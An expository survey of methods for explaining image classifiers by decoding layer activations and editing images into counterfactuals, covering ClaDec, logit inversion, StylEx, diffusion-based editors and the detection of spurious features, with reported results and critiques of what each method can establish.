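A detail can be missing from a reconstruction because the layer discarded it or because the decoder cannot reproduce it. Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, built ClaDec ("classifier-decoder") to separate these causes. They freeze a classifier and train a decoder to rebuild each image from one layer's activations, minimising the squared pixel difference. They also train a reference autoencoder with the same architecture, whose encoder learns to preserve the image instead of classifying it. They attribute a missing detail to the classifier if it is absent only from ClaDec's picture, but if it is absent from both, the decoder may be the cause.

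Suppose images vary in two independent ways, brightness with a variance of 9 and shape with a variance of 1, and the code is a single number. The autoencoder encodes brightness, which leaves an average squared error of 1. A classifier that relies on shape encodes shape instead, so ClaDec, which decodes the classifier's code, draws every image with average brightness and has an error of 9, even though it reproduces shape more accurately than the autoencoder does.

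The main experiments used Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 small grey images of clothing in ten classes. When Schneider and Vlachos decoded handbags from the last layer, which has only ten numbers, ClaDec's picture and the reference both lost the fine texture, but only ClaDec's lost the grey tones. For a misclassified sandal, the holes had already disappeared two layers before the output. ClaDec's picture looked like a sneaker, while the reference still showed a sandal.

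*Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022), the journal version, adds CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Using the last layer's activations, the decoder reconstructed a photograph of a black girl as a picture of a white woman. This suggests that the layer had lost details of her appearance, but not that it had replaced them with a white woman's. A decoder that minimises squared error draws roughly the average of the training images with similar activations, so it fills in missing details with whatever is common in those images.

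The reference also has an advantage over ClaDec because its encoder learns a code that suits the decoder. Schneider and Vlachos decoded a classifier at several stages of training. With random weights, the reconstruction error was 5.4, compared with 3.3 for the reference. After 64 passes through the training data, the classifier's error was 6.1, so about three quarters of the final gap existed before training. A detail that only ClaDec loses may therefore be missing because of the classifier's architecture rather than its training. Decoding the same network with random weights is a useful second control.

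### Readable pictures and faithful ones

To measure fidelity, Schneider and Vlachos trained one new classifier on ClaDec's pictures and another on the reference pictures. They reasoned that faithful pictures should make the task easier to learn, even if they resemble the originals less. The table gives the new classifiers' accuracy, with ClaDec first.

| Classifier under study | Last layer | Second to last | Fifth from last |
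|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, Fashion-MNIST | 90.5% / 91.7% | 91.8% / 92.1% | 92.7% / 91.5% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 31% / 37% | 41% / 37% | 49% / 43% |
| ResNet-10, CIFAR-100 | 38.9% / 50.8% | 60.2% / 53.2% | 60.4% / 60.5% |

ClaDec's pictures often did better than the reference at earlier layers but worse at the last layer, the one closest to the decision. The 2020 paper found the opposite for the last layer of a smaller VGG network on Fashion-MNIST, with 89% for ClaDec and 83% for the reference, so the result evidently depends on the network.

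ClaDec's extended version adds a second term to the decoder's loss:

loss = (1 − α) · Σ (X_i − X̂_i)² + α · Loss(C(X̂), Y),

where X̂ is the decoded picture, C the fixed classifier and Y the true class. The gradient of the new term passes through the classifier to the decoder, as in coupled training. For a VGG network, raising α had these effects:

| α | Reconstruction error | New classifier's accuracy |
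|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 90.1% |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 90.3% |
| 1 | 285.5 | 90.3% |

As α rose, the handles of the handbags became more alike. At α = 1, people could no longer recognise anything in the pictures, yet the new classifier learned just as well from them as from any others. Schneider and Vlachos regard the pictures with a higher α as more faithful to the model. The classifier has more influence on them, but the same is true of fooling images. The new classifier can learn from pictures that are easy to sort, even if they don't show how the original classifier sorts photographs.

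Using the true class, Y, also hides the classifier's mistakes, which the pictures should explain. If the classifier labels a sandal as a sneaker, the new term rewards a picture that the classifier would label as a sandal. Replacing Y with the classifier's own label for the original image would avoid this.

Schneider and Vlachos also asked 59 people, most of whom did not know what deep learning was, to compare original images with ClaDec's pictures. The researchers judged 98% of the 295 answers valid, and the answers covered shape, colour, texture and logos. Participants could therefore describe what had changed, but the study did not test whether these changes mattered to the classifier.

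### Rebuilding a photograph from its logits

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, rebuilt photographs from an ImageNet classifier's logits alone. They had only 1,000 logits for each image of 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. Their decoder follows the design of BigGAN. It starts from 120 random numbers, and the logits z adjust every channel at several depths:

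y′ = γ(z) · (y − mean) / (standard deviation) + β(z),

where y is a value in the channel and small trained networks compute γ and β. The discriminator gives each image x the score (w + Wz) · Ψ(x), where Ψ(x) is a list of image features. The part with w assesses whether the image looks real, and the part with W assesses whether it fits the logits. A realistic picture of the wrong scene therefore scores poorly.

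The reconstructions usually preserved the kind of object, colours, textures and general background, but not reliably the scene's left-right orientation or the position and number of objects. When the researchers kept the logits fixed and drew new random numbers, mainly pose, size and position changed, which suggests that the logits contain little information about them.

Teterwak and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-152 with an adversarially trained one, which had learned from images with small alterations chosen to cause mistakes. Four people judged 64 pairs of reconstructions, and in 76.5% of their judgements they found the adversarially trained network's picture closer to the original. A computed measure of visual distance from the original was also lower for that network, at 0.31 compared with 0.38 for the ordinary one. Earlier researchers had also obtained better pictures from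 adversarially trained networks, but they searched over pixels using the classifier's gradients, which might be more useful in such networks. Teterwak and colleagues' decoder uses no gradients from the classifier, so their result is better evidence that the adversarially trained network's logits contain more visual detail.

A convincing reconstruction can still lack what the classifier relied on. Teterwak and colleagues passed reconstructions of 500 photographs from 50 classes back through the classifiers. When the adversarially trained network had classified the original correctly, it gave the reconstruction the same label only 54% of the time. The ordinary network did so 49.3% of the time.

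The logits also contain information that cannot affect the answer. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 2.3, 1.3 and 0.3. But shifting the adversarially trained network's logits in this way changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstructions. Brightening the original photographs also shifted this network's logits, so the overall level of the logits carries information about brightness.

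### Changing one unit at a time

A decoder can also draw activations that no photograph produced. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, did this for the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, whose activations directly determine the logits. They used StyleGAN-XL, a pretrained generator that can draw all the ImageNet classes. For each of several classes, they generated 5,000 images and recorded each image's code w and the activations r it produced in ResNet-50. They then fitted a linear map by least squares:

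w ≈ A r + b.

To study a unit, they raise its activation from the lowest to the highest observed value while keeping the other activations fixed, then convert each set of activations into a code and generate an image from it. The map from activations to codes is linear, so raising a given unit always moves the code in the same direction.

Nobody could inspect the image sequences for 2,048 units by eye, so Wehrheim and colleagues measured the changes automatically. A segmentation network marks nine parts of the image, such as ears, eyes and legs. The researchers compute the area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle of each. For any one of these measures, such as area, they summarise how concentrated the changes are:

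sparsity = (√k − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√k − 1),

where x lists the changes in the k parts, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With nine parts, a unit that changes only the ears scores 1, and a unit that changes all nine equally scores 0. A few units had high scores, including some that mainly changed the legs or ears, but many changed several parts together.

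The researchers also passed the altered images back through ResNet-50. They called a unit relevant to a class if changing it altered the probability of that class by more than 0.15 on average. Some units were relevant to several dog breeds, but none was relevant to the border collie. This test measures the effect on the classifier's answer, but the generator can influence the result. The layer after these units is linear, so a unit's direct effect on a logit is its weight times the change in its activation. If the weight is 0.02 and the activation rises by 2, the unit directly adds 0.04 to the logit. If the new image raises the logit by 3, almost all of the increase must come from other units that the image also activated.

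The linear map depends on which features tend to occur together in StyleGAN-XL's images. If its long-snouted dogs tend to have dark fur, a unit that responds only to snouts may appear to respond to dark fur too. Wehrheim and colleagues have applied the method only to generated images so far, and it does not yet work for vision transformers.

### Checking whether the picture matches the layer

In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, Shirahama, Yanobu and colleagues (2025) explicitly aim to generate images whose features at a given layer match those of a chosen photograph. They use Stable Diffusion, a pretrained diffusion model, without further training. At each denoising step, they estimate the finished image, compute its features in the network under study, and adjust the step to reduce the squared distance between those features and the photograph's.

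For ResNet-50's penultimate layer, the distances were between about 2 and 16. An earlier diffusion decoder, which took the features as input but did not check the result against them, gave distances of 70 to 481. For comparison, ten similar photographs of elephants were 171 apart on average. The test covered only 15 photographs, with three runs each, and each ResNet-50 run took about two and a half hours.

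If two visibly different images have almost the same features at a layer, that layer barely distinguishes them, however the images were made. For example, CLIP's image encoder produced closely matching features for a normal dog and for pictures of a dog with malformed legs and tail, so those features apparently contain little about the anatomy of legs and tails. Details that the original and the decoded picture share are weaker evidence of what the features contain, because Stable Diffusion may add trees behind a dog even if the features contain no information about trees.

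A reconstruction can also mislead by leaving out information that the classifier uses. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) trained a diffusion decoder on ResNet-50's last grid of activations. ResNet-50 gave 63% of the reconstructions the same label as the original photograph, but only 22% when the decoder received just each channel's average over all positions. ResNet-50 calculates its answer from those averages alone, so they contained everything that determined the label, and the decoder failed to put it into the picture.

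### Information kept and information used

Even a perfect decoder would not show which of the information in a layer affects the decision. ResNet-50 computes its logits from the 2,048 activations h of its penultimate layer:

s = W h + b.

Any change v in the activations for which Wv = 0 doesn't change the logits. Since W has only 1,000 rows, such changes span at least 1,048 of the 2,048 dimensions. A decoder receives all of h, so it can draw details that depend entirely on these unused dimensions.

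In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built a classifier in which every step is invertible, so its final layer contains the entire image. But the classifier uses only 1,000 of that layer's numbers, as logits, and ignores the rest. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to the 30.4% of an ordinary ResNet-18. *i-RevNet* (2018) had already shown that a network could keep all the information about an image up to its last convolutional layer and still match the accuracy of comparable ResNets.

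Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits of one image with the unused final-layer numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. A decoder for this layer could reproduce every photograph perfectly without showing which numbers affected the classification. The researchers achieved roughly the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152 by searching for an image with the required logits.

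If almost any content can accompany the same logits, the logits alone cannot determine the image. Teterwak and colleagues could still rebuild photographs from logits because their BigGAN-style decoder had learned which photographs usually accompany which logits. Its picture shows a likely photograph with those logits, and some of the detail comes from that learned association.

A classifier's reliance on a feature can also change while the decoded layer stays the same. According to *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), networks trained on data with spurious features often learn the object's features as well, but the last layer may give the spurious ones too much weight. Retraining only that layer made large ImageNet models rely less on backgrounds and textures. The earlier layers don't change, so a decoder attached to the penultimate layer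 would produce the same pictures before and after retraining, just as VITAL would for the two toy rules about dogs and snow.

ClaDec's results also show that a layer can preserve information the classifier does not use. Schneider and Vlachos placed a grey square at each of 16 positions in an image and ranked the positions by how much ClaDec's reconstruction changed. For a ResNet on small colour photographs, decoding the last layer gave a useful ranking. Covering the top-ranked area reduced accuracy to 37.7%, while covering the bottom-ranked one left it at 52.0%. For the fifth layer from the end, the figures were 46.6% and 45.3%, so the ranking no longer identified the areas that mattered to the classifier. That layer still preserves plain backgrounds well, so a grey square on a white background changes the reconstruction a great deal even if the classifier does not need the background.

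Establishing that a classifier uses a feature requires changing the feature and measuring the output. In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) first tested what FaceNet, a face-recognition network, retains by generating many faces from the same activations and checking what stayed constant. Glasses persisted at every layer they examined, which showed that FaceNet had kept the information, while pose varied more in the deeper layers. They then edited one attribute of a face at a time and measured how far FaceNet's output moved. The output depended on the glasses, moving by 1.00 on average when they were changed, compared with 0.80 for a beard and 0.83 for a smile.

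## Editing an image until the classifier changes its answer

Someone had to think of testing glasses to discover that FaceNet's output depends on them. StylEx, a method from Google, searches for such attributes automatically. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to redraw photographs, changed one of its internal numbers at a time, and looked for the changes that most affected a classifier's answer.

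A counterfactual image is one edited until the classifier changes its answer, so its score can be compared with the score before the edit. If the rest of the image stays the same, the edit must account for the difference. A preferred input has only one high score, to which everything in the picture may have contributed. The comparison is how a counterfactual can separate the two toy rules about dogs in snow. It also starts from an ordinary photograph, the kind of image whose classification needs explaining.

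### A generator that preserves the classifier's answer

StylEx uses StyleGAN2, a GAN that converts its input code into a long list of numbers called style coordinates, which adjust the generator's layers. Wu and colleagues had observed that a single coordinate often controls one visible attribute. But an ordinary StyleGAN2 is trained only to produce images that its discriminator accepts as real, so it may never learn to draw a small detail that a particular classifier relies on.

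StylEx therefore includes the classifier in the training, with its weights fixed. An encoder E, trained together with the generator G, turns a photograph x into a code. The generator computes the style coordinates from this code and the classifier's output C(x), and draws a reconstruction:

x′ = G(E(x), C(x)).

The encoder makes it possible to edit any given photograph, and including C(x) encourages the coordinates to represent things that affect the classifier's answer. The training loss is

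loss = adversarial + regulariser + reconstruction + classifier.

The adversarial term rewards realistic pictures, and the regulariser encourages changes of equal size in the code to produce changes of similar size in the image. The reconstruction term compares x′ with x by their pixels, their codes, and LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on another network's features.

The classifier term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the classifier's probabilities for x′ from those for x. If the classifier assigns a photograph 90% cat and 10% dog but its reconstruction 50% each, the term is 0.51. The term's gradient passes through the classifier to the generator and the encoder, as in coupled training, but here the generator also learns from photographs.

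The classifier term trains the generator to redraw a diseased retina so that the classifier still labels it diseased. The term doesn't measure whether the generator has drawn the right lesion, so a faint pattern that fools the classifier could lower it just as well.

### Finding a few coordinates among many

A search procedure called AttFind then selects the coordinates. To find what would change a classifier's answer from cat to dog, it starts with images that the classifier does not label as dogs. For each image, it moves every style coordinate up and down, redraws the image and records the change in the dog logit. It averages these changes over the images and discards any coordinate that raises the average logit in both directions.

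The coordinate and direction with the highest average become the first attribute. AttFind then removes every image where this attribute raised the dog logit by more than a set threshold, and repeats the comparison on the remaining images. It stops when it has enough attributes or has run out of images.

An invented example with four cats and a threshold of 2 shows the effect of removing images. The numbers are changes in the dog logit.

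| Attribute | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded ears | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Rounder pupils | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Open mouth | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.15 |

AttFind chooses the ears first and removes cats 1 and 2. For the other two cats, the average effect is 0.3 for the pupils and 2.3 for the mouth, so AttFind chooses the mouth second, even though the pupils have a greater effect over all four cats. AttFind favours attributes that work on images the earlier choices didn't, so an attribute's low place in the list is weak evidence that the classifier makes little use of it.

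To explain a classifier's answer for a single photograph, StylEx can rank the attributes by how much each one affects that answer on its own. It can also combine attributes, adding the most effective remaining one at each step until the answer changes. For one diseased leaf, three attributes each had a small effect, but together they changed the answer to healthy.

### How many answers the edits changed

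Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues tested StylEx on classifiers for cats and dogs, wild cat species, the perceived age and gender of faces, diseased leaves, 200 kinds of birds, and diabetic macular oedema (DME), a swelling of the retina. For cats and dogs, the main attributes included eye shape, folded ears and an open mouth. The project page for *Explaining in Style* lists the top two retinal attributes as "exudates" and "cotton wool", both visible signs of retinal damage. For leaves, it lists the base colour and a rotten tip.

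"Explaining in Style" measured how often changing at most ten attributes changed the classifier's answer on 1,000 random images. One comparison applied AttFind to an ordinary StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier. The other selected the coordinates whose values differed most between the classes, a method from Wu and colleagues.

| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, ordinary StyleGAN2 | Wu and colleagues' selection |
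|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cats | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

The last two columns both use an ordinary StyleGAN2, so the large gap for faces comes from how the coordinates were selected. Coordinates that differ between the classes often have little effect on the classifier's answer. AttFind measures the effect of each change, so it avoids the ones that do little. For faces, including the classifier in the generator's training added less than one percentage point.

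The ordinary generator drew only retinas that the classifier labelled healthy, so no edit could show what the classifier treats as disease. Someone with only that generator might have concluded that the classifier's answer was very stable. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that StylEx needed 40 attributes to change 94% of the answers.

A user study tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants watched two animations of one attribute, then chose which of two further animations showed the same attribute, so guesses would be correct 50% of the time. They chose correctly 96% of the time for perceived gender, 98.3% for perceived age, 91.6% for leaves and 93.3% for cats and dogs. With Wu and colleagues' coordinates, the figures were 78.3%, 85%, 91% and 65%, respectively.

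Other participants described each attribute of the face and cat–dog classifiers in one to four words. For every StylEx attribute except one, all the descriptions shared a word, such as "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier. This was true of fewer than half of Wu and colleagues' coordinates. People could recognise and name most of the StylEx changes, but nobody asked them to predict how the classifier would respond to a new photograph.

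### Cataracts, eyeliner and X-ray exposure

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks on photographs of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers interpreted the attributes.

Some of the features that raised a classifier's score were well-known signs, such as spokes in the lens for cataract and an enlarged left side of the heart for an abnormal X-ray. Less prominent blood vessels on the surface of the eye raised the score for low haemoglobin, as did thicker eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex. The apparent exposure of an X-ray also affected the abnormality score, perhaps because hospitals often use portable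 machines for sicker patients. The paper describes this effect inconsistently, as overexposure in one place and underexposure in others.

These edits show what affects the classifier, which may differ from what distinguishes sick people from healthy ones. Lang and Mosseri (2022), in *Introducing StylEx*, state that the method "explains a classifier, not reality". For example, thickening the corneal arcus, a ring in the eye that becomes more common with age, lowered the score for poorly controlled blood sugar, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel attributed this to the source of the photographs, a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were unusually healthy.

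The experts could see some changes but could not describe them. The method also needs images with a fairly standard layout. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues warn that StyleGAN can perform poorly on images that vary widely in background, pose and distance, such as dermatology photographs.

### What a changed answer leaves open

An edit may change features other than the one it is named after. The eyeliner attribute was also associated with a higher score for female sex. The panel's explanation would predict this, but it would also happen if the edit subtly altered other signs of sex along with the make-up. Checking this would require photographs of the same people with and without eyeliner.

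Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested how such side effects influence people, using a classifier whose behaviour they could measure. It sorted computer-drawn animals made of blocks into two kinds. Leg position affected its decisions most, followed by the animal's colour and the shape of the blocks. The background had no consistent effect. The classifier was an invertible network, so they could move an image's features along the last layer's weights and run the network backwards to get a counterfactual image, without a separate generator.

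Of 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers about which attributes were relevant. Those who saw counterfactual images were right 84.5% of the time, not significantly more than the 80.8% for those who saw 50 ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score. The counterfactuals made answers about colour more accurate (82.3% against 59.2%) but answers about the background less accurate (79.0% against 95.8%). The background changed slightly in the counterfactuals, and 12 participants took this as a sign that it was relevant.

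The size of a visible change was also a misleading guide to how much the classifier relied on a feature. The classifier relied more on colour than on shape, but the counterfactuals changed the shape of the blocks by 0.62 on average and the colour by only 0.44, as measured by another network.

Even a clean edit shows only that the change was enough to alter the answer in the images tested. Removing eyeliner might change the answer for one person, even though the classifier predicts low haemoglobin for many others who wear none. A different edit might also have changed the classifier's answer for the first person. An edit that leaves the answer unchanged does not show that the attribute is irrelevant, because other features may still support that answer.

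### Counterfactuals without a generator

The generator's influence is another concern. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that an external encoder can introduce bias if it is not aligned with the classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) avoids trained generators.

The method first finds small sets of pixels that explain the classifier's positive answers. A set is sufficient if the classifier gives the same answer when a mask covers everything else. It is complete if it is sufficient and covering only that set changes the answer. To edit a scan that the classifier labels healthy, the method finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels diseased and collects the pixel values in that scan's explanation. It then moves the values in a small patch of the healthy scan towards these values, step by step, and tries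 a larger patch if the answer does not change.

The version with complete explanations changed the classifier's answer for 85% of 560 brain scans while staying within an LPIPS distance of 0.25 from the original, and for 67% of 277 skin lesion images within a distance of 0.48. A GAN and a diffusion model changed more answers on the skin images when larger differences were allowed. The GAN's results were unusually similar to one another, which suggests it had learned one standard way of changing the answer.

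However, the method copies pixel values without their arrangement, so the patch need not look like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, not simulate a disease. Such an edit can show that a few brighter pixels are enough to make the classifier answer "tumour", but it may reveal little about how the classifier recognises the shape of a real one.

### Faster edits that look more natural

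Much recent work uses diffusion models, which can edit more varied photographs than StyleGAN but need many steps per image. *MaskDiME* (2026) reduces unwanted changes by using the classifier's gradients to limit the edit to part of the image. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does something similar in a compressed code. It uses flow matching, in which a network turns noise into an image by repeatedly predicting which direction to move the code.

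The classifier pulls the code in another direction, u. When u partly opposes v, CLEAR splits it into a part along v and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the first:

û = u⊥ + (1 − β) u∥, where β rises from 0 to 1 as the conflict grows.

Suppose v is (1, 0) and u is (−7, 24). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.28. CLEAR divides this by −0.5 to get a β of 0.56, so û is about (−3.1, 24).

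On photographs of faces, CLEAR changed a classifier's answer about smiling in 99.6% of cases. It was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME, an earlier diffusion method. Its FID was 2.18, compared with 2.51 for MaskDiME and 18.1 for DiME, and it changed fewer facial attributes than either. When Zeng and colleagues kept all of u, FID rose to 4.47. When they removed all of the opposing part, the share of changed answers fell to 95.6%.

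Reducing the classifier's influence makes the pictures more natural but increases the generator's influence. CLEAR copies the original pixels everywhere outside a chosen region, so the lack of change there is not evidence that the region was well chosen. At each step, the region is a single connected area around the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important, so if a classifier relied on both the mouth and a distant part of the background, CLEAR could not edit both in the same step.

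*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets users switch named concepts on and off. The method builds the classifier into the diffusion model, so the edits explain that classifier, not an existing one trained separately.

### One direction at a time

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) objected that researchers had focused too much on image quality and small changes. Their method, SCE, aims for explanations that are also faithful, easy to understand and varied enough to show different reasons for an answer. It is slow because it searches with gradients. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (October 2026) presented DiDAE, which makes its edits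 without gradients.

DiDAE starts from a foundation model, a large pretrained network such as CLIP, and keeps it fixed. A dictionary lists directions in the model's representation z, some of which correspond to things like hair colour. To edit an image, DiDAE changes its coefficient c for one direction v:

z′ = z + (c′ − c) v,

where c′ is the highest or lowest value found in a set of validation images. A diffusion decoder draws the result, using a second code to preserve details such as pose and layout. A linear approximation of the classifier determines whether to raise or lower the coefficient, and the real classifier then labels the finished picture.

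The table compares SCE with DiDAE on classifiers for synthetic squares, hair colour in faces and tumours in tissue. The researchers trained each classifier on images in which a spurious feature always or almost always accompanied the class. "Transferable flips" is the share of images for which the edit also changes the answer of a separately trained copy of the classifier. Checking the edit on this copy helps exclude patterns that fool only one network. Diversity measures how much two edits of the same image differ, and sparsity measures how far each edit is limited to one feature.

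| Measure | Squares, SCE / DiDAE | Faces, SCE / DiDAE | Tissue, SCE / DiDAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable flips | 92.1% / 81.9% | 96.5% / 58.9% | 43.0% / 58.3% |
| Diversity | 73.3 / 66.1 | 22.8 / 71.8 | 0.0 / 7.9 |
| Sparsity | 84.0 / 75.5 | 29.5 / 61.1 | 16.3 / 31.5 |
| Gain | 90.6% / 77.0% | 23.4% / 35.5% | 22.2% / 35.0% |
| Images per second | 0.02 / 47.8 | 0.02 / 14.3 | 0.02 / 0.35 |

DiDAE was thus between 17 and about 2,400 times as fast. It flipped the classifier's answer less often on faces, partly because its edits were cleaner. The classifier relied on both hair colour and sex, so changing only one left the other supporting the original answer. A method that changed both at once would flip more answers but explain less.

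Bender, Kunz and colleagues trust the gain measure most. A teacher picks out counterfactuals in which only the spurious feature changed, and the researchers retrain the classifier on them with the original label. Gain is the share of missing accuracy that retraining recovers, with accuracy averaged over all combinations of class and spurious feature. If accuracy rises from 57% to 64%, the classifier has recovered 7 of the 43 missing points, a gain of 16%. A meaningless pattern that changes every network's answer can score well on the other measures, but retraining on it should not improve accuracy.

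But gain measures how useful the images are for repairing the classifier, not how faithfully they explain its answers. Realistic images that mixed hair colour and sex more evenly might improve the hair-colour classifier even if they didn't explain its original answers. The comparison with SCE is also uncertain for faces and tissue, because SCE ran only once on each, and DiDAE's gain on tissue varied by about 10 points between runs.

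DiDAE can also search a dictionary for features that nobody has named in advance. It selects candidate directions from the linear approximation, edits the images, and counts a flip only if the real classifier changes its answer and the target coefficient changes as intended. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier to associate jets of water with fireboats. The water-jet direction ranked first, with 92 confirmed flips. The linear approximation predicted 309 flips for a direction automatically labelled "hertfordshire", but only 4 were confirmed.

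For a classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars, the search found graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported, and a new candidate, railway tracks. The 40 confirmed flips overstate the evidence for tracks. Many of these edits redrew the whole scene, often leaving an empty track, which the classifier labelled a freight car. Because the classifier had only two possible answers, removing the passenger car could have been enough to change the answer. On real photographs with tracks, it mislabelled only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars.

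## Using diffusion models to find what a classifier responds to

DiDAE could propose railway tracks only because its dictionary contained a direction for them. A text-to-image diffusion model can draw a much wider range of scenes, so several recent methods search for inputs that make it produce images a classifier responds to. The generator and classifier both stay fixed, as in DGN-AM, but the generator was trained on a huge collection of captioned images instead of ImageNet alone. The search can therefore find more of what the classifier responds to, but the generator can also add more details that come from its own training and not from the classifier.

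### Optimising a diffusion model's inputs

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) searches the inputs of Stable Diffusion using the gradient of a classifier's score. Its version of the denoising procedure adds no fresh noise, so the finished image depends only on the inputs and the gradient can pass back through every denoising step.

The inputs are the random code z that the process starts from and two text encodings at each step, one for the prompt and one for an empty prompt. Stable Diffusion predicts the noise with each encoding and exaggerates the difference, which makes the image follow the prompt more closely. DiG-IN adjusts all of these inputs:

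minimise over z, C₁ … C_T, ∅₁ … ∅_T: L(image),

where C_t and ∅_t are the encodings at step t, and L is a loss that depends on the task. An ordinary prompt supplies the starting values. The search then changes the encodings separately at each step, so they no longer have to correspond to any words.

### Images on which two classifiers disagree

One use of DiG-IN is to compare two classifiers, f and g. The search starts from a picture of class y and looks for an image that f assigns to the class and g does not:

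maximise P_f(y | x) − P_g(y | x).

A feature that raises both classifiers' probabilities equally cancels out. If Stable Diffusion tends to draw leaves around a cabbage, and leaves add 0.1 to both probabilities, adding leaves does not help the search. Leaves may still appear in the picture, but the change from the starting picture shows what the two classifiers respond to differently.

Augustin and colleagues compared an ordinary vision transformer with an adversarially trained one. The search turned cabbages, koalas and bears into smooth, cartoon-like versions with the same shapes. For one cabbage, the adversarially trained network's probability rose from 57% to 82%, while the ordinary network's fell from 95% to 0%. Most of the disagreement came from the ordinary network, which evidently needed more than the outline of a cabbage to recognise one. Earlier studies had also found that adversarially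 trained networks rely more on shape.

Another comparison was between an ImageNet classifier and CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with the name of each class. The search found waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron", stone bridges that it labelled "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table that it labelled "wooden spoon". For "space bar", the picture showed those words in front of a starry background. CLIP apparently combined the parts of each name without recognising the object that the whole name refers to.

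An image that separates two classifiers could be a fooling image for one of them, so Augustin and colleagues looked for real photographs with the same content, and CLIP made the same kinds of mistakes on those. They found the photographs by searching with text encodings and show only two for each mistake, so this check does not measure how common the mistakes are. The evidence is strongest for bridges, because CLIP labels 14% of the viaduct photographs in ImageNet's validation set as steel arch bridges.

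### Units for particular kinds of leaves

DiG-IN can also maximise the activation of a single unit in a classifier's last layer before the logits. A vision-language model first lists the objects in the five training images that activate the unit most. Stable Diffusion then generates eight pictures of each object, and the starting prompt uses the object whose pictures activate the unit most on average.

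For one unit, the best object was "water". Two pictures drawn from that prompt activated the unit at 0.02 and 2.12, compared with 7.95 and 7.24 for two training photographs. After optimisation, the activations were 17.61 and 16.42. Three other units also responded to water. Pictures made for any one of the four units activated that unit at 12.7 to 18.2 on average, and each of the other three at no more than 2.7 on average. Another group of units responded to different kinds of leaves, such as yellow leaves on the ground and green leaves in bushes.

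A label such as "leaves" would have hidden these differences, but the pictures may exaggerate them. Each picture shows what activates one unit most strongly, whereas an ordinary photograph of a garden might moderately activate several of the leaf units. The starting object also influences the result, and Augustin and colleagues visualise only one concept per unit.

### Spurious features across ImageNet

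Some of the units that contribute most to a class's logit respond to the object's surroundings. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) aimed to find such units with little human labour. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because units in such networks are easier to interpret. For each class, they multiplied each unit's average activation by its weight in the class's logit and kept the five units with the highest products.

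Five online workers then judged each unit by looking at the five images that activated it most, along with heatmaps and copies of the images that a pixel search had exaggerated. A unit counted as spurious for a class if most workers thought it responded to a separate object or the background, and as core otherwise. In 232 classes, workers judged 160 of 1,160 units to be spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious cases among 5,000, spread over 357 classes.

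These labels do not show whether a feature ever determines the classifier's answer. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for harmful spurious features, which are enough to make the classifier predict a class when its object is absent. In the toy example, snow is harmful under rule A, which accepts an empty ski slope, but not under rule B.

One study split each class's logit into contributions from patterns of units that vary together across the class's training photographs. For each pattern, it used an adversarially trained network to run a short pixel search from a plain grey image. If the resulting picture showed mainly something other than the object and the network still gave the class a high probability, the pattern was likely to be spurious. One researcher inspected ten patterns per class, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious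 features remained in 233 classes, including bird feeders for "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car".

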